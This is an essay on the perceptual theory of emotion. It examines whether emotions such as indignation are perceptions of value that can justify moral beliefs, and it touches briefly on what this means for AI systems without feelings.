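# Emotions as Perceptions of Moral Value, in Humans and in AI

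## What the perceptual theory of emotion claims

The perceptual theory of emotion holds that emotions are perceptions of value or closely resemble them. On this view, fear presents a thing as dangerous in something like the way sight presents a poppy as blue. The theory is relevant to ethics because people also feel emotions about right and wrong. Many defenders of the theory think a person can learn that an act is unjust by feeling indignant at it.

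*Seeing What to Do* (Döring, 2007) gives the example of watching a toddler being harshly punished for accidentally dropping his ice cream. You become indignant, and your indignation makes you step in and protest. For the indignation to make sense of the protest, and not merely cause it, it must carry the information that the punishment is unjust. According to Döring, it does, because the punishment seems unjust to you while you are indignant, just as a cat seems to be on a mat when you see it there. You don't infer the injustice from premises, and you don't have to accept that the punishment is unjust, since you can doubt what you feel just as you can doubt your eyes in bad light.

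The indignation in this example is an episode, which begins when you see the punishment and later fades. Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, distinguishes such episodes from lasting dispositions, like a child's fear of dogs, and from moods like gloom, which do not seem to be about anything in particular. Episodes need not be short. One of Tappolet's cases is a child who lives in constant fear of shelling and stays tense even in sleep. An emotion's object is what the emotion is about, here the punishment. The emotion gets its object from another state of mind, which philosophers call its cognitive base. Here, that is your seeing what happens. If you had read about the incident or remembered it years later, the cognitive base would have been a belief or a memory, but the object would still have been the punishment.

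The evaluative property in this case is injustice. An evaluative property is one that makes whatever has it good or bad in some way. Each type of emotion corresponds to its own evaluative property: fear to danger, anger to offence, and sadness to loss. Philosophers often call this property the emotion's "formal object", a medieval term. An emotion is appropriate, or fitting, when the thing it is about really has that property.

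### Between feeling and judgement

The perceptual theory grew out of dissatisfaction with two older accounts. According to one of them, the feeling theory, an emotion is how it feels to have it. The psychologist William James gave the best-known version in 1884. He held that the sight of something exciting changes the body directly and that "our feeling of [bodily] changes as they occur IS the emotion", so we are afraid because we tremble. The physiologist Walter Cannon objected that the inner organs react in much the same way in fear and in anger, so awareness of these reactions cannot distinguish the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), research has still not settled how much bodily reactions differ between emotions.

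Tappolet puts less weight on that dispute than on the simpler point that fear can be mistaken. Fear of a spider on your arm is mistaken when the spider is harmless, whereas an itch or a headache is not right or wrong about anything outside the body. An onlooker who was indignant at the toddler's punishment, and then found out that nobody had punished him, would have been wrong about the child and the adult, even though she had felt her own pulse accurately.

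Modern defenders of the judgement theory, among them Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum, follow the Stoics in treating emotions as judgements of value. On this view, to be angry with someone is to judge that he has wronged you. This explains how emotions can be about things and can be correct or incorrect, since judgements are about things and are true or false. But the theory seems to tie emotion too closely to judgement. Tappolet points out that a sparrow can fear a cat, though it surely does not judge that the cat is fearsome, because it lacks the concepts. Döring gives an example of judgement without emotion, in which you and a friend stand before a gorilla in a zoo and both judge it to be dangerous, but only your friend feels fear. People also go on fearing things that they judge to be safe, and this does not feel like holding two contradictory opinions. Milona (2021), in *The Attitudinalist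 Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, names that observation as a major reason why many philosophers have left the judgement theory for the perceptual one.

Nussbaum answers by widening the notion of judgement to include a wordless acceptance of how the world seems, which infants and animals are capable of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "judgement" then covers so much that the theory is at best trivially true. This acceptance is also close to what the perceptual theorists want.

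Perceptual theorists keep the feeling theory's idea that emotions are felt and the judgement theory's idea that emotions represent the world and can get it right or wrong, but they drop the requirement of concepts. Tappolet compares seeing a jagged blue mountain range with judging that it is jagged and blue. Seeing is like a picture and judging is like a description, and only the description requires you to have the concepts "jagged" and "blue". In the same way, fear can represent a dog as fearsome to a creature with no concept of the fearsome. Döring also holds that the feeling is part of the evaluation. If you notice that the gorilla's cage is open, you may still say "the gorilla is dangerous", just as you did when you were calm, but the danger now affects you, and Döring takes this to be a change in how you represent the animal.

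Tappolet calls emotions perceptual *experiences* of evaluative properties. The word "experiences" allows for error, because you cannot perceive that a grey cat is black, but you can have an experience in which it looks black. On this view, emotions are perceptions of value "unless they misfire".

### Where the idea comes from

For most of its history, Western philosophy treated emotion as a threat to knowledge. Kant thought that "affect makes us more or less blind", a line that Deonna and Teroni (2025), in *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?*, take as typical of the tradition. One exception was Anthony Ashley Cooper, Earl of Shaftesbury, whom Milona counts among the perceptual theorists for a work of 1699. The clearest forerunner is the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong, who argued in *On Emotional Presentation* (1917) that emotions present values to us, and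 that these values exist independently of those emotions and of anyone's attitude. The philosopher Raspa reads him as holding that emotions let us know what the world is like.

The present debate dates from Ronald de Sousa's *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), which Sabine Döring credits with the pioneering discussion of the analogy between emotion and the senses. The other theorists mentioned most often are Robert C. Roberts, Christine Tappolet, Jesse Prinz and Döring herself, and their theories differ. Prinz takes the analogy most literally. He holds that an emotion is a perception of changes in one's own body, and that it represents danger, for example, because it has the function of being set off by danger. Roberts describes emotions as "construals", ways things appear to someone in the light of what she cares about. For example, a father sees a fire as a threat because he wants his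 daughter to be safe. De Sousa stresses how emotions make some things stand out and push others into the background. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places him among the "quasi-perceptual" theorists, who think that emotions are importantly like perceptions without being perceptions. Tappolet has since compared emotions instead to the way the mind represents magnitudes such as distance, partly because emotions, unlike colour vision, depend on a cognitive base.

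Milona distinguishes the claim that an emotion is only a felt representation of value from the weaker claim that the representation is one part of the emotion, perhaps alongside a tendency to act. Nearly all perceptual theorists make the stronger claim, but Milona thinks the weaker one would serve most of their purposes, including explaining how people come to know about value.

### Three claims that come apart

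The *perceptual theory* is about the mind, since it says what emotions are. It is easy to move without noticing from there to a claim about knowledge, the *justification thesis*, which says that having an emotion gives you immediate, though defeasible, justification for the matching belief about value. Tappolet makes this inference explicitly, arguing that if seeing a poppy as blue gives you some justification for believing that it is blue, then it is plausible that fearing a thing gives you some justification for believing that it is fearsome. The *indispensability thesis* is stronger. It says that knowledge of value ultimately depends on emotion, so someone who never felt anything could not gain it on her own.

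Carter, in *Epistemic Perceptualism, Skill and the Regress Problem*, points out that the perceptual theory does not entail the justification thesis. Suppose that indignation is a perceptual experience of injustice. It might still lack what makes sight trustworthy, perhaps because it is wrong far more often or because a bad night's sleep is enough to bring it on. The perceptual theory would then be true, but the onlooker's indignation would not support her belief about the toddler. Deriving the justification thesis requires an extra premise, roughly that emotions share with the senses whatever gives the senses their authority. Döring does not supply one, and acknowledges leaving open when a person is entitled to take an emotion at face value. The toddler example therefore shows how things seem to the onlooker, but not whether she should believe they are that way.

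The entailment also fails in the other direction, since an emotion could justify a belief without being a perception. Deonna and Teroni describe a view on which beliefs are justified when they come from a reliable process, and fear is a kind of alarm. On this view, fear justifies the belief in a threat if the alertness it brings leads mostly to true beliefs about threats.

Döring comes closest to the indispensability thesis when writing about amusement. If your friend does not see what is funny about somebody's over-the-top behaviour, you can point to the features that amuse you, and he may guess from these that the behaviour is amusing. But on Döring's account he is then making a prediction, and strictly speaking he is not in a position to call the behaviour amusing himself. Others, including Mark Johnston, compare values with colours, which we can access only through sight. But Döring adds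 that danger seems different, since anyone can infer that a gorilla with an open cage is dangerous. So the justification thesis can hold where the indispensability thesis fails, just as seeing the wheelbarrow in the shed justifies you in believing that it is there, even though a neighbour's word would also justify that belief.

The indispensability thesis can hold without the justification thesis, though this is less obvious. Deonna and Teroni discuss the idea that emotions give people their grasp of concepts such as offence without being evidence that the concept applies in a particular case. On this view, you would need anger to know what an offence is, but being angry today would give you no reason to think anyone had offended you.

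We could perceive injustice directly or infer it by reasoning. The ice cream case has some of the immediacy of a joke, but one can also reason that a small child does not deserve harsh treatment for an accident.

### Immediate and prima facie justification

In the justification thesis, justification is *immediate* when it does not depend on an inference. If you see a red apple on the table, you are justified in believing it is there without first arguing that your eyes usually work. Carter's parallel example for emotion is admiring a stranger. According to the thesis, your admiration by itself gives some support to your belief that the stranger is admirable, without a further premise such as "I rarely admire the wrong people".

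Philosophers care about this because of an old problem, the regress of justification. You believe that the cobra in front of you is fearsome because its teeth can break the skin, because broken skin hurts, because pain is bad, and so on, and each belief seems to need another to justify it. If an emotion can justify a belief without itself being a belief, the regress can end with the emotion.

Justification is *prima facie* when it holds unless something else the person knows or learns defeats it. If a neighbour tells you that the wheelbarrow is in the shed, you are justified in believing it, but learning that he is unreliable would *defeat* that justification. In Carter's example, you are admiring the stranger when somebody falsely tells you that you have swallowed a drug that distorts your emotional responses. Once you believe this, your admiration no longer justifies you in thinking the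 stranger admirable. The onlooker at the ice cream stand would be in a similar position if she realised that she had been snapping at everyone since breakfast.

Tappolet regards prima facie justification as a minimal status that is not hard to attain. Carter replies that a minimal status may still be hard to attain. A wild guess does not give its author any justification, so something has to distinguish emotions from guesses, and their similarity to perception in other respects may not be enough.

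### From danger to injustice

Most of the stock examples in this literature involve fear of snakes, dogs, gorillas or spiders. What holds for fear and danger may not hold for indignation and injustice. Tappolet warns that what is true of one kind of emotion need not be true of another, and works mainly with fear, disgust and admiration. Some psychologists and philosophers class indignation with the "higher cognitive" emotions, which depend on concepts and thoughts that vary between cultures. Tappolet doubts that the distinction is sharp, since fearing that it will rain tomorrow also takes some thought. Still, a sparrow can fear a cat, while an onlooker can't be indignant on the child's behalf until she understands that he dropped the ice cream by accident and that the adult is punishing him for it.

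Danger is also easier to check than injustice. People largely agree about what danger is, and if you are wrong about the dog, you may find out from whether it bites. Someone who is wrong about injustice gets no comparable evidence. The parent may regard the punishment as ordinary discipline, and Döring notes that the indignant onlooker may herself believe that parents have the right to decide how to bring up their children. She and the parent could agree on every detail of what happened and still disagree about whether it was unjust.

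Döring holds that emotions represent things in light of the subject's concerns, so fear of the gorilla reveals your concern to escape unharmed. This suits danger well, because a danger is always a danger to somebody. Deonna and Teroni compare pride at a daughter's graduation with indignation at a newspaper report of a father who has viciously beaten his toddler. The pride is appropriate largely because of your attachment to her, but the indignation is appropriate whether or not you are attached to the child. They say you have to care about justice in order to *feel* indignation, but it would be just as appropriate if you did not care. If they are right, concern explains why some people notice an injustice and others do not, but it does not help to make the thing unjust. Some philosophers disagree because they hold that all value rests on what people care about. But to reveal injustice in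 the way Meinong had in mind, indignation would have to reveal something that exists regardless of our attitudes, which fear does not have to do.

The same questions arise for artificial intelligence, because an AI system may have no emotions, or only internal states that serve some of the functions of emotions without being felt. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats as an open question whether a system that experiences nothing could have emotions. If the indispensability thesis is true, a system without emotions could know about injustice only secondhand, from people who have felt it. Otherwise, the system might come to know about injustice through argument or a form of perception that involves no feeling.

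## The argument from the likeness between emotion and the senses

The main argument for the perceptual theory is by analogy. Tappolet compares emotions with ordinary sensory experiences, such as seeing a field of blue poppies. She finds seven features they share and concludes that emotions are perceptual experiences too.

Emotions and sense perceptions are both felt. There is something it is like to see blue, and something it is like to be afraid or disgusted. Both are also automatic. You cannot choose to see white snow as orange, or decide to feel fear when you don't. You can breathe slowly to hold off panic or go for a walk to calm your anger, but this controls the emotion only indirectly, much as closing your eyes controls what you see.

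Emotions and sensory experiences are both guided by the world. A blue poppy causes you to see blue, and a huge dog running towards you causes you to feel fear. Imagination looks like an exception, because you can frighten yourself by picturing a walk along a narrow cliff. Tappolet answers that this fear still responds to what is in the imagined scene. This answer is a little strained, since you made the scene up.

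Emotions and sensory experiences both have *correctness conditions*, since each can get its object right or wrong. An experience of poppies as blue is correct only if the poppies are blue, and fear is fitting only if its object is fearsome. We criticise people for fearing harmless things, and Tappolet takes this as a sign that fear represents its object as fearsome.

Emotions and sense perceptions are both *informationally encapsulated*, meaning that your other beliefs have only a limited effect on them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after you have measured them. Fear of a tiger can likewise persist when you know the tiger is behind iron bars.

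Tappolet uses *inferential isolation* to mean that you don't infer an emotion from premises, as you do a conclusion. If you fear that a friend was hurt in an accident and then learn that he is fine, the fear fades. The news caused the change, but on her view you did not infer anything. You also don't infer one emotion from another. A gardener who fears that heavy rain will ruin her poppies will probably be relieved if they survive, but she is not irrational if she feels no relief.

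Finally, emotions and sensory experiences both have *analogue content*, which changes continuously with the thing represented. Shades of blue vary smoothly, and so does your experience of them. Fear, too, can grow with the danger. The philosopher C. D. Broad remarked that intense fear might suit a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow. Indignation seems to work the same way, since a small unfairness warrants less of it than a great one.

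### Representing value without concepts

We can see more shades than we have colour concepts for, which is one reason to think seeing does not depend on concepts. Tappolet defines a concept as a part of a thought that affects what you can infer from it. For example, you can infer that at least two animals are black from "this cat is black" and "this crow is black", because both contain the concept "black". Sensory experiences do not combine into inferences like this, so she takes their content to be non-conceptual. She says the same about the evaluative part of an emotion's content.

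An emotion may require concepts for some of its content even if it doesn't require a concept of the value it represents. Fearing a financial meltdown requires the concept of a financial meltdown but, according to Tappolet, not the concept of the fearsome. Similarly, an onlooker who feels that it is unjust to punish a toddler for an accident would need to understand what accidents and punishments are, but would not need the concept of injustice. If this is right, a child could feel that a punishment is unjust before having any idea of injustice, and might even get the idea from the feeling.

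Whiting (2012), in *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?*, doubts that an emotion can represent a thing as dangerous or fearsome to someone who lacks the relevant concepts. To be dangerous is to pose a threat to someone's interests, and to be fearsome is presumably to merit fear. Whiting cannot see how anyone could represent a thing as a threat, or as meriting something, without having the concepts of threat and merit. One might reply that people can notice a property without having the concepts that define it. A square has four right angles, but a toddler who has never heard of right angles can see that a tile is square. The reply works less well for injustice, because the toddler can see the tile's corners, but no one can see what a child deserves in the same way.

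### What emotions lack

Tappolet also gives a long list of differences. Emotions have no sense organ comparable to the eye. They depend on a cognitive base, whereas sight does not. You can even fear an imaginary monster, though you cannot see one. Most emotions are pleasant or unpleasant, which philosophers call their *valence*, but the sight of a poppy need not be either. Emotions are also closely tied to action.

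Emotions are easier to influence than the senses. You may fear rain if you have planned a hike, but not if you want water for the garden. You are likely to be less indignant at an offensive remark when you are in a calm mood. Culture shapes what triggers our emotions, and our tendencies to feel them can change a good deal over a lifetime, while our eyesight works in much the same way throughout.

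Tappolet thinks some of these contrasts are exaggerated. People often say that when we introspect on seeing something, we find only the thing seen, but when we introspect on fear, we find a pounding heart and frozen muscles. Yet the best way to convey your disgust at a rotting carcass is to describe the carcass and the worms in it. Attraction and fear toward the same thing, which seem to conflict, may also both be correct, since a climbing route over a high cliff can be both attractive and fearsome.

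She accepts that other differences are real but argues that they do not matter. Proprioception, our sense of where our limbs are, has no organ comparable to the eye. Speech perception arguably uses both sight and hearing, and has no organ of its own. So perception does not require a dedicated organ. She proposes a liberal account on which perception is "a kind of awareness of things and qualities", and says that the features emotions share with sense perception matter most. She thinks anyone who prefers to call emotions "quasi-perceptions" is mainly disagreeing about words.

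The examples show that a perception needs no special organ. They do little to explain away the other differences, because proprioception does not start from a belief and does not noticeably depend on culture. The definition is also ambiguous. If being aware of a quality means being in touch with one that is really there, then emotions count as perceptions only if they put us in touch with values, which is what the critics doubt. If it means only that something seems to have the quality, emotions may qualify easily, but then calling them perceptions gives us no reason to trust them as we trust sight.

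The features that emotions share with perceptions also occur in reactions that are not perceptions. When a loud bang makes you jump, your reaction is felt and automatic, the world causes it, and you did not infer it from anything. Knowing that the bang is coming may not prevent it, and a louder bang makes you jump more. Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones point out in *Do Emotions Represent Values?* that being startled is directed outwards but does not involve representing anything as startling. Being startled lacks correctness conditions, so the argument depends heavily on whether emotions have them in the sense that perceptions do.

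In *Are emotions perceptions of value (and why this matters)?*, Kurth, Crosby and Basse (2018) argue that the differences count against the argument for another reason. They suggest that perceptual states inform us about things, whereas desires and intentions shape how we respond to things. Emotions have valence, are tied to action and can be criticized as irrational. We would expect these features in a state that shapes our responses, but they would be puzzling in one that only informed us.

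Yip, in *Emotion as High-Level Perception*, gives what I think is the best answer, which is to stop counting likenesses.

 

Yip argues that emotions may have other functions, as long as they also have those of perception. Perception gives us access to properties in the world, lets us act in response to them, and justifies our beliefs about them. A difference between emotion and perception matters only if it prevents emotions from doing one of these things. This test is fairer than the liberal definition, but passing it shows only that emotions could do these things. Whether they actually give us access to value and justify beliefs about it is still in dispute.

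Kurth and colleagues also ask how emotions could give us direct access to values. When you fear a dog, you are aware of the dog only because you see or hear it, yet Tappolet holds that the fear makes you directly aware of its fearsomeness. She notes that values depend on natural features, so a dog with sharp teeth and a short temper is likely to be fearsome. Kurth and colleagues reply that this does not explain why we should have direct access to the fearsomeness but only indirect access to the teeth. The same puzzle arises in the toddler example. The onlooker sees the dropped ice cream and the harsh treatment, but it is unclear how her indignation makes her directly aware of the injustice.

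### Emotion as a sense of magnitude

In 2023 Tappolet developed what she calls the Receptive Theory from her later comparison of emotions to the mind's representations of magnitudes such as distance. Animals and infants can represent quantities without having the concept of number. These representations are analogue and non-conceptual, as she thinks emotions are, but they arise further from the sense organs than an experience of colour does. The "re" in the theory's name comes from "reaction", because an emotion reacts to a cognitive base, and the "ceptive" comes from "perceptive".

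Comparing emotions to representations of magnitude removes three of the objections. Representations of magnitude have no organ of their own, so emotions can lack one too. These representations can draw on other mental states, as emotions draw on a cognitive base. They also do not require causal contact with the thing represented, which allows for the fear you feel when told that a tiger is loose in the neighbourhood.

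Emotions have valence, but a sense of how far away a tree is has no obvious valence, and the new comparison also does not explain this difference. It is also hard to say how an emotion mirrors a value. The hands of a clock mirror time because they advance as time passes. The strength of your indignation might mirror the degree of injustice, but it also depends on your mood. We can find out that a clock has stopped by looking at another clock, and we can check a guess about distance with a tape measure, but we have no similar instrument for injustice.

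The change may also make the comparison with sight less attractive, because part of its appeal was that sight seems to put us in direct contact with things. If emotions are more like estimates the mind forms from information it already has, an emotion can be only as good as that information.

### Emotion as high-level perception

Yip keeps the comparison with perception but argues that emotions are an example of a different kind, high-level perception. When you look at a basketball, you see something orange and round. Philosophers disagree about whether you also *see* that it is a basketball or only judge this from the colour and shape. Those who think you see it believe in high-level perception.

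The comparison helps because high-level perception faces many of the same objections, and its defenders have already worked out replies. The philosophers Jérôme Dokic and Stéphane Lemaire argue that an emotion does not itself present danger; you see the animal, and your beliefs, habits and past experience add the danger. Critics of high-level perception similarly say that the mind adds "basketball" to what the eyes deliver. Yip replies that the brain has to work out even depth, using the input from both eyes and cues such as texture, and we still say that we see it. So a result can still be a perception when some of the processing behind it happens outside awareness.

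High-level perception can also move us. The philosopher Susanna Siegel describes talking to someone whose fringe has fallen over one eye, and experiencing the hair as calling out to be brushed aside. If that experience is perceptual, indignation could be too, even though it makes us feel pulled towards action. However, Yip's argument assumes that high-level perception exists. It gives someone who thinks that we see only colours, shapes and the like little reason to count emotions as perceptions.

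Following Robert Roberts, Yip treats emotions as construals that use concepts. This seems to leave infants and many animals without emotions, a consequence Tappolet wanted to avoid but Yip partly accepts. In the first months of life, babies' facial expressions do not match well with the events that should cause the corresponding emotions. Babies may have only general good and bad feelings at that age, and become capable of anger once they can construe a situation as frustrating the control they expected to have. Yip's account fits indignation better than a sparrow's fear, since an onlooker must understand a good deal to feel indignant at the toddler's punishment.

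But high-level perception often has to be learned, and people can learn it badly. Yip compares a professional basketball player with an amateur who has practised sloppily. Both seem to see which shots they can make, but the amateur is often wrong. Yip suggests that emotions may similarly justify beliefs only in people who have had a proper emotional upbringing. People without one may not get feedback as clear as the amateur gets when he misses.

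### What makes a feeling represent injustice

All of this assumes that indignation represents injustice, and not some other property or nothing at all. Whiting argues that emotions do not represent value. A perception has to present its content in some manner, as sight presents an apple visually. Emotions cannot present value through the five senses, because many people who are blind and deaf can still feel fear, and being afraid is nothing like seeing or hearing. The remaining possibility is that emotions present value through feeling, but Whiting finds only an unpleasant, edgy sensation in the guts and limbs when he considers what fear feels like, and the danger is not part of that sensation.

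When a feeling seems to have content, Whiting thinks we are confusing it with the thought that causes it. If you are smug about having built a house, you have a pleasant feeling and you realise that you built the house, but only the realisation is about the house. Whiting also thinks the feeling could not have hidden content, because a conscious feeling is just as it appears to be.

This argument relies on introspection, and people who introspect disagree. The philosopher Jonathan Mitchell, whom Yip quotes, considers fear of a gorilla and finds that being moved in this way seems to make you aware of how dangerous the animal is. There is no obvious way to settle which of them has described the experience correctly. Schroeter and colleagues raise a similar problem that does not depend on introspection. Applied to indignation, their argument runs roughly as follows:

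1. Indignation can justify the belief that an act is unjust in the way that sight justifies beliefs about colour only if indignation itself represents the act as unjust.
2. We should say that a state represents a property only if we need to say so in order to explain how the state works and what it does.
3. Nobody has shown that we need to say that indignation represents injustice in order to explain it.
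4. So nobody has shown that indignation can justify the belief in the way that sight does.

Two examples help explain the second premise. Some bacteria contain tiny magnetic structures that line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down towards the oxygen-poor water they need. The mechanics fully explain how the bacteria move, so it adds nothing to say that the structures represent north, or oxygen-poor water, or safety. Vision is different, according to the philosopher Tyler Burge. If you tilt a plate, the pattern of light that reaches your eye changes, but you still see a round plate. To explain this, we have to say that the visual system represents the plate's shape as something distinct from the changing light. Schroeter and colleagues ask whether emotions represent value in a similar way, and find no clear sign that they do.

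Someone could reject the first premise and say that indignation supports beliefs in another way. Schroeter and colleagues themselves accept that emotions correlate with evaluative facts in many normal conditions and so can serve as evidence of them. But indignation would then support the belief the way a gauge reading does, without providing the immediate justification that Tappolet and Döring have in mind.

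Most replies target the third premise. The simplest is that emotions must represent values because they can be fitting or unfitting. But salivating is fitting when there is food in front of you, and salivating does not represent food. So the fact that fear can be fitting does not show that it has correctness conditions like those of sight. This is a serious problem for the argument by analogy, since correctness conditions are what distinguish emotions from being startled.

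A second reply comes from psychologists who hold that emotions involve *appraisals*, quick evaluations of how events affect one's interests. They call appraisals representations because appraisals help produce flexible behaviour. Schroeter and colleagues object that this notion of representation is far too weak for the argument, because it implies that all flexible behaviour comes from representations.

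Prinz says that fear represents danger because it evolved to be set off by danger. But a response can evolve because of one property and be sensitive to another. Frogs evolved to snap at flies because flies are food, but a frog will also snap at small pellets repeatedly. Its eyes more plausibly represent something small, dark and moving than food. Similarly, a five-year-old chooses ice cream over broccoli because it is sweet, even if humans evolved to like sweet foods because those foods are nutritious. Indignation might have evolved because it helped people deal with unfair treatment, and still be a response to something cruder, such as a large person shouting at a small one.

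We might say instead that indignation represents whatever normally causes it, but that would pick out the property of *causing* indignation, and we wanted the property of *deserving* it. The philosopher Michelle Montague appeals to resemblance, and suggests that the badness of feeling sad resembles the badness of a friend's death. Schroeter and colleagues answer that the badness of the feeling is trivial beside that of the death. They also point out that an insult does not seem to resemble the anger it provokes, because it expresses contempt.

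The content may also come from elsewhere in the mind, as Dokic and Lemaire believe. This seems quite plausible for indignation. The onlooker has learned over many years what small children can be blamed for, and this may be why the punishment strikes her as unjust. Tappolet agrees that if the content came from elsewhere, it would be misleading to say that emotions inform us about value. They would be like red flags attached to information we had gathered in some other way.

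Dokic and Lemaire argue that a feeling could at most present a thing's power to cause that feeling, whereas being admirable is more than having the power to cause admiration. Tappolet replies that a thing's shape is not a power to cause experiences either, and we see shapes. That is a good reply to the claim that values could not be perceived at all. But vision scientists can explain a lot about how we come to see shapes, and nobody has a comparable account of how indignation comes to represent injustice.

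### How much the analogy can establish

Tappolet's seven features make a fairly good case that emotions are more like perceptions than like judgements. They are less relevant to the justification thesis, because none of them concerns whether emotions are usually right. Having correctness conditions means only that an experience can be right or wrong. Tappolet herself writes that emotions misfire "more often than not", since we fear many harmless things and get angry at many people who have done nothing offensive. She rests her case for that thesis on direct access to value rather than on reliability, but the analogy does not establish that we have such access.

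The argument also does not establish that there are any values to perceive. Yip notes that one could deny that anything really has evaluative properties and still hold that emotions are perceptions. Emotions would then be like an illusion that never goes away, which is still a perceptual experience.

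## Emotions that persist against better judgement

Emotions and sense perceptions can both persist when you know better. Philosophers call an emotion *recalcitrant* when it persists even though the person judges that its object lacks the evaluative property it seems to have. In an example that Döring borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, Fiona is afraid of frogs. She has studied them carefully and is convinced that they pose no threat, but she can't help seeing them as dangerous.

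Döring also gives an example from David Hume, in case Fiona's fear seems like a phobia that tells us little about ordinary emotion. A man hangs from a high tower in an iron cage. He knows that the iron will hold him, but he "cannot forbear trembling" when he looks down. Most people would tremble too, so we can't explain his fear by saying that something is wrong with him.

Döring compares these cases with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal. If you had believed that the lines were unequal, measuring them would have obliged you to give up the belief, because it would be absurd to say "I know that the lines are the same length, but I believe that one is longer." You can sensibly say "I know that the lines are the same length, but I see one as longer." What you see conflicts with what you believe, but you don't contradict yourself, because seeing the lines as unequal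 does not commit you to thinking that they are. Döring calls this conflict without contradiction. Fiona can likewise say that she knows frogs are harmless and still fears them. She would be contradicting herself if her fear were a judgement that frogs are dangerous, so Döring concludes that emotions are not judgements.

This is a strong argument against the judgement theory, but it gives less support to the perceptual theory. You can also imagine that the lines are unequal, or wish they were, without contradicting what you know. So a state can conflict with a belief in this way without being a perception. Döring's comparison must also depend on the fact that frogs *seem* dangerous to Fiona while she is afraid. Merely imagining a dangerous frog would not make the frog in front of her seem dangerous.

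### Whether a recalcitrant emotion is irrational

The philosopher Bennett Helm thinks this comparison understates how irrational recalcitrant emotions are. As Tappolet explains the objection, Helm agrees that the judgement theory makes Fiona too irrational, since it implies that she believes a contradiction. But the perceptual theory seems to make her not irrational at all, just as nobody is irrational for seeing a straight stick as bent when half of it is under water. Fiona's fear does seem somewhat irrational, so Helm rejects both theories and treats emotions as a special kind of assent.

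Michael Brady adds that a person with a recalcitrant emotion seems to be required to resolve the conflict. Fiona should either stop fearing frogs or reconsider whether they are harmless. It would make no sense to tell someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines that she should stop seeing them as unequal.

Döring replies to Helm's related claim that the illusion involves no real conflict because you have already dismissed what you see as illusory. In her view, there is a conflict because you normally rely on both your eyes and your beliefs to find out about the world, and here they disagree. The same is true of Fiona's fear and her knowledge of frogs. This explains why both cases involve conflict, but not why only Fiona seems to be at fault.

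Brady tries to explain the difference while still holding that emotions resemble perceptions. He points out that emotions like fear capture attention and then hold it. When you are afraid of a dog, you keep watching it, in effect checking whether it really is dangerous. This is useful if you are unsure, but Fiona has already made up her mind about frogs, so by her own standards she is wasting her attention. People do not keep checking the Müller-Lyer lines in this way.

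Tappolet objects that emotions affect attention in very different ways. Disgust often makes you look away, boredom lets your mind wander, and joy tends to widen your attention. All of these can be recalcitrant. You might feel slightly disgusted by a tiny bug in your salad, although you judge that it isn't disgusting and that you should keep eating. Your attention may move away from the bug for a moment, but that is hardly a waste. She adds that even if the bent-looking stick did grab your attention, this might be a nuisance, but you would not be irrational for seeing it as bent.

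In a later paper, Brady says that a recalcitrant emotion is irrational because it inclines you to accept a view of things that you have rejected, and to act on it. Tappolet replies that the senses also incline us to believe what they present. Emotions are more closely connected with action than the senses are, although you can admire a landscape without wanting to do anything about it. But an inclination to act would explain why Fiona's fear might lead her to do something foolish, not why the fear is irrational even if she stays where she is.

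Tappolet's own solution is that our emotional dispositions are plastic, meaning experience can reshape them. Rhesus monkeys seem to have an innate readiness to fear snakes, but they only develop the fear after seeing other monkeys frightened by one. People's emotional dispositions also change with therapy or a move to different surroundings. Fiona may be unable to stop her fear when a frog appears, but she could probably become less afraid of frogs over time, whereas nobody can do much to stop seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal. Tappolet appeals to the principle that you can only be required to do what you are able to do, at least indirectly. On this view, calling Fiona's fear irrational means that something may be wrong with her disposition to fear and that she should try to improve it.

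Unlike Brady's explanation, this one applies to every kind of emotion. But a reaction does not seem irrational just because it can be changed. Doctors can often make a person less allergic to pollen, yet nobody thinks hay fever is irrational. Tappolet could reply that hay fever does not represent pollen as dangerous, so it cannot be mistaken. An emotion would then be irrational only if it misrepresented its object and the person could do something about it.

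Hume's prisoner meets both conditions, since he is in no danger and could probably get used to heights. But it is far from clear that he should, because a fear of falling is useful in ordinary life.

Milona's answer in *What Perceptualists Can Say About Reasons for Emotion* (2024) draws on cases like that of Adrian, who is about to step from a cliff onto a glass-floored walkway. He knows that the glass will hold him, but he is terrified. Milona thinks that Adrian's fear is inaccurate but that he is not at all irrational. Stepping off a cliff is usually deadly when there seems to be only air below, so a disposition that produces fear in this situation is working well. It would be more worrying if Adrian felt nothing. Milona compares him to someone watching a good ventriloquist, who hears the puppet speak because her senses are working as they should.

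Milona calls such cases "clear-eyed distortion". The person knows the emotion is inaccurate, but it comes from a disposition that works well, and the person is not open to criticism for having it. Some of his other examples involve moral emotions. A lorry driver hits a child who runs out from behind some bushes, and feels guilty even though he could not have avoided the collision. We might worry about a driver who felt no guilt. Someone who betrays a lover in a video game may feel a little guilty, despite knowing that the lover is only a character in a program.

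Milona attributes this persistence to informational encapsulation. This encapsulation makes errors harder to correct, but he thinks it also lets us react quickly and guards against mistaken judgements. If your fear of a drop vanished as soon as you judged yourself safe, it would be no help if you were wrong. While the fear lasts, it keeps your attention on the drop and gives you a chance to reconsider.

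People are always open to criticism for believing something while recognising that the evidence shows it to be false, but not always for having an emotion that persists against their better judgement. Milona takes this difference as a sign that we assess emotions as we assess sense experiences, by whether the system that produces them works well. He can still allow talk of reasons for emotions. A reason for someone to be at work this evening is really a reason for them to intend to go there. Similarly, Milona suggests, a reason to be angry at a politician is really a reason to intend to do something that will bring the anger about, such as thinking about the politician's lies.

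Milona's answer works better for Adrian than for Fiona. Looking down from a great height is usually a sign of danger, but meeting a frog is not, so Fiona's disposition to fear frogs is probably not working well. Milona could say that the fault lies in the disposition and that Fiona has a reason to do something about it, which is close to Tappolet's view. But neither view will satisfy someone who is sure that the fear itself is irrational when Fiona feels it, because neither explains why it would be.

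Both answers meet Helm's objection to the perceptual theory, since they explain why we criticise some recalcitrant emotions without treating those emotions as judgements. But Adrian's fear counts as working well only because similar fears are usually accurate about danger, and neither answer shows that indignation is as reliable about injustice.

### When the emotion is right and the judgement is wrong

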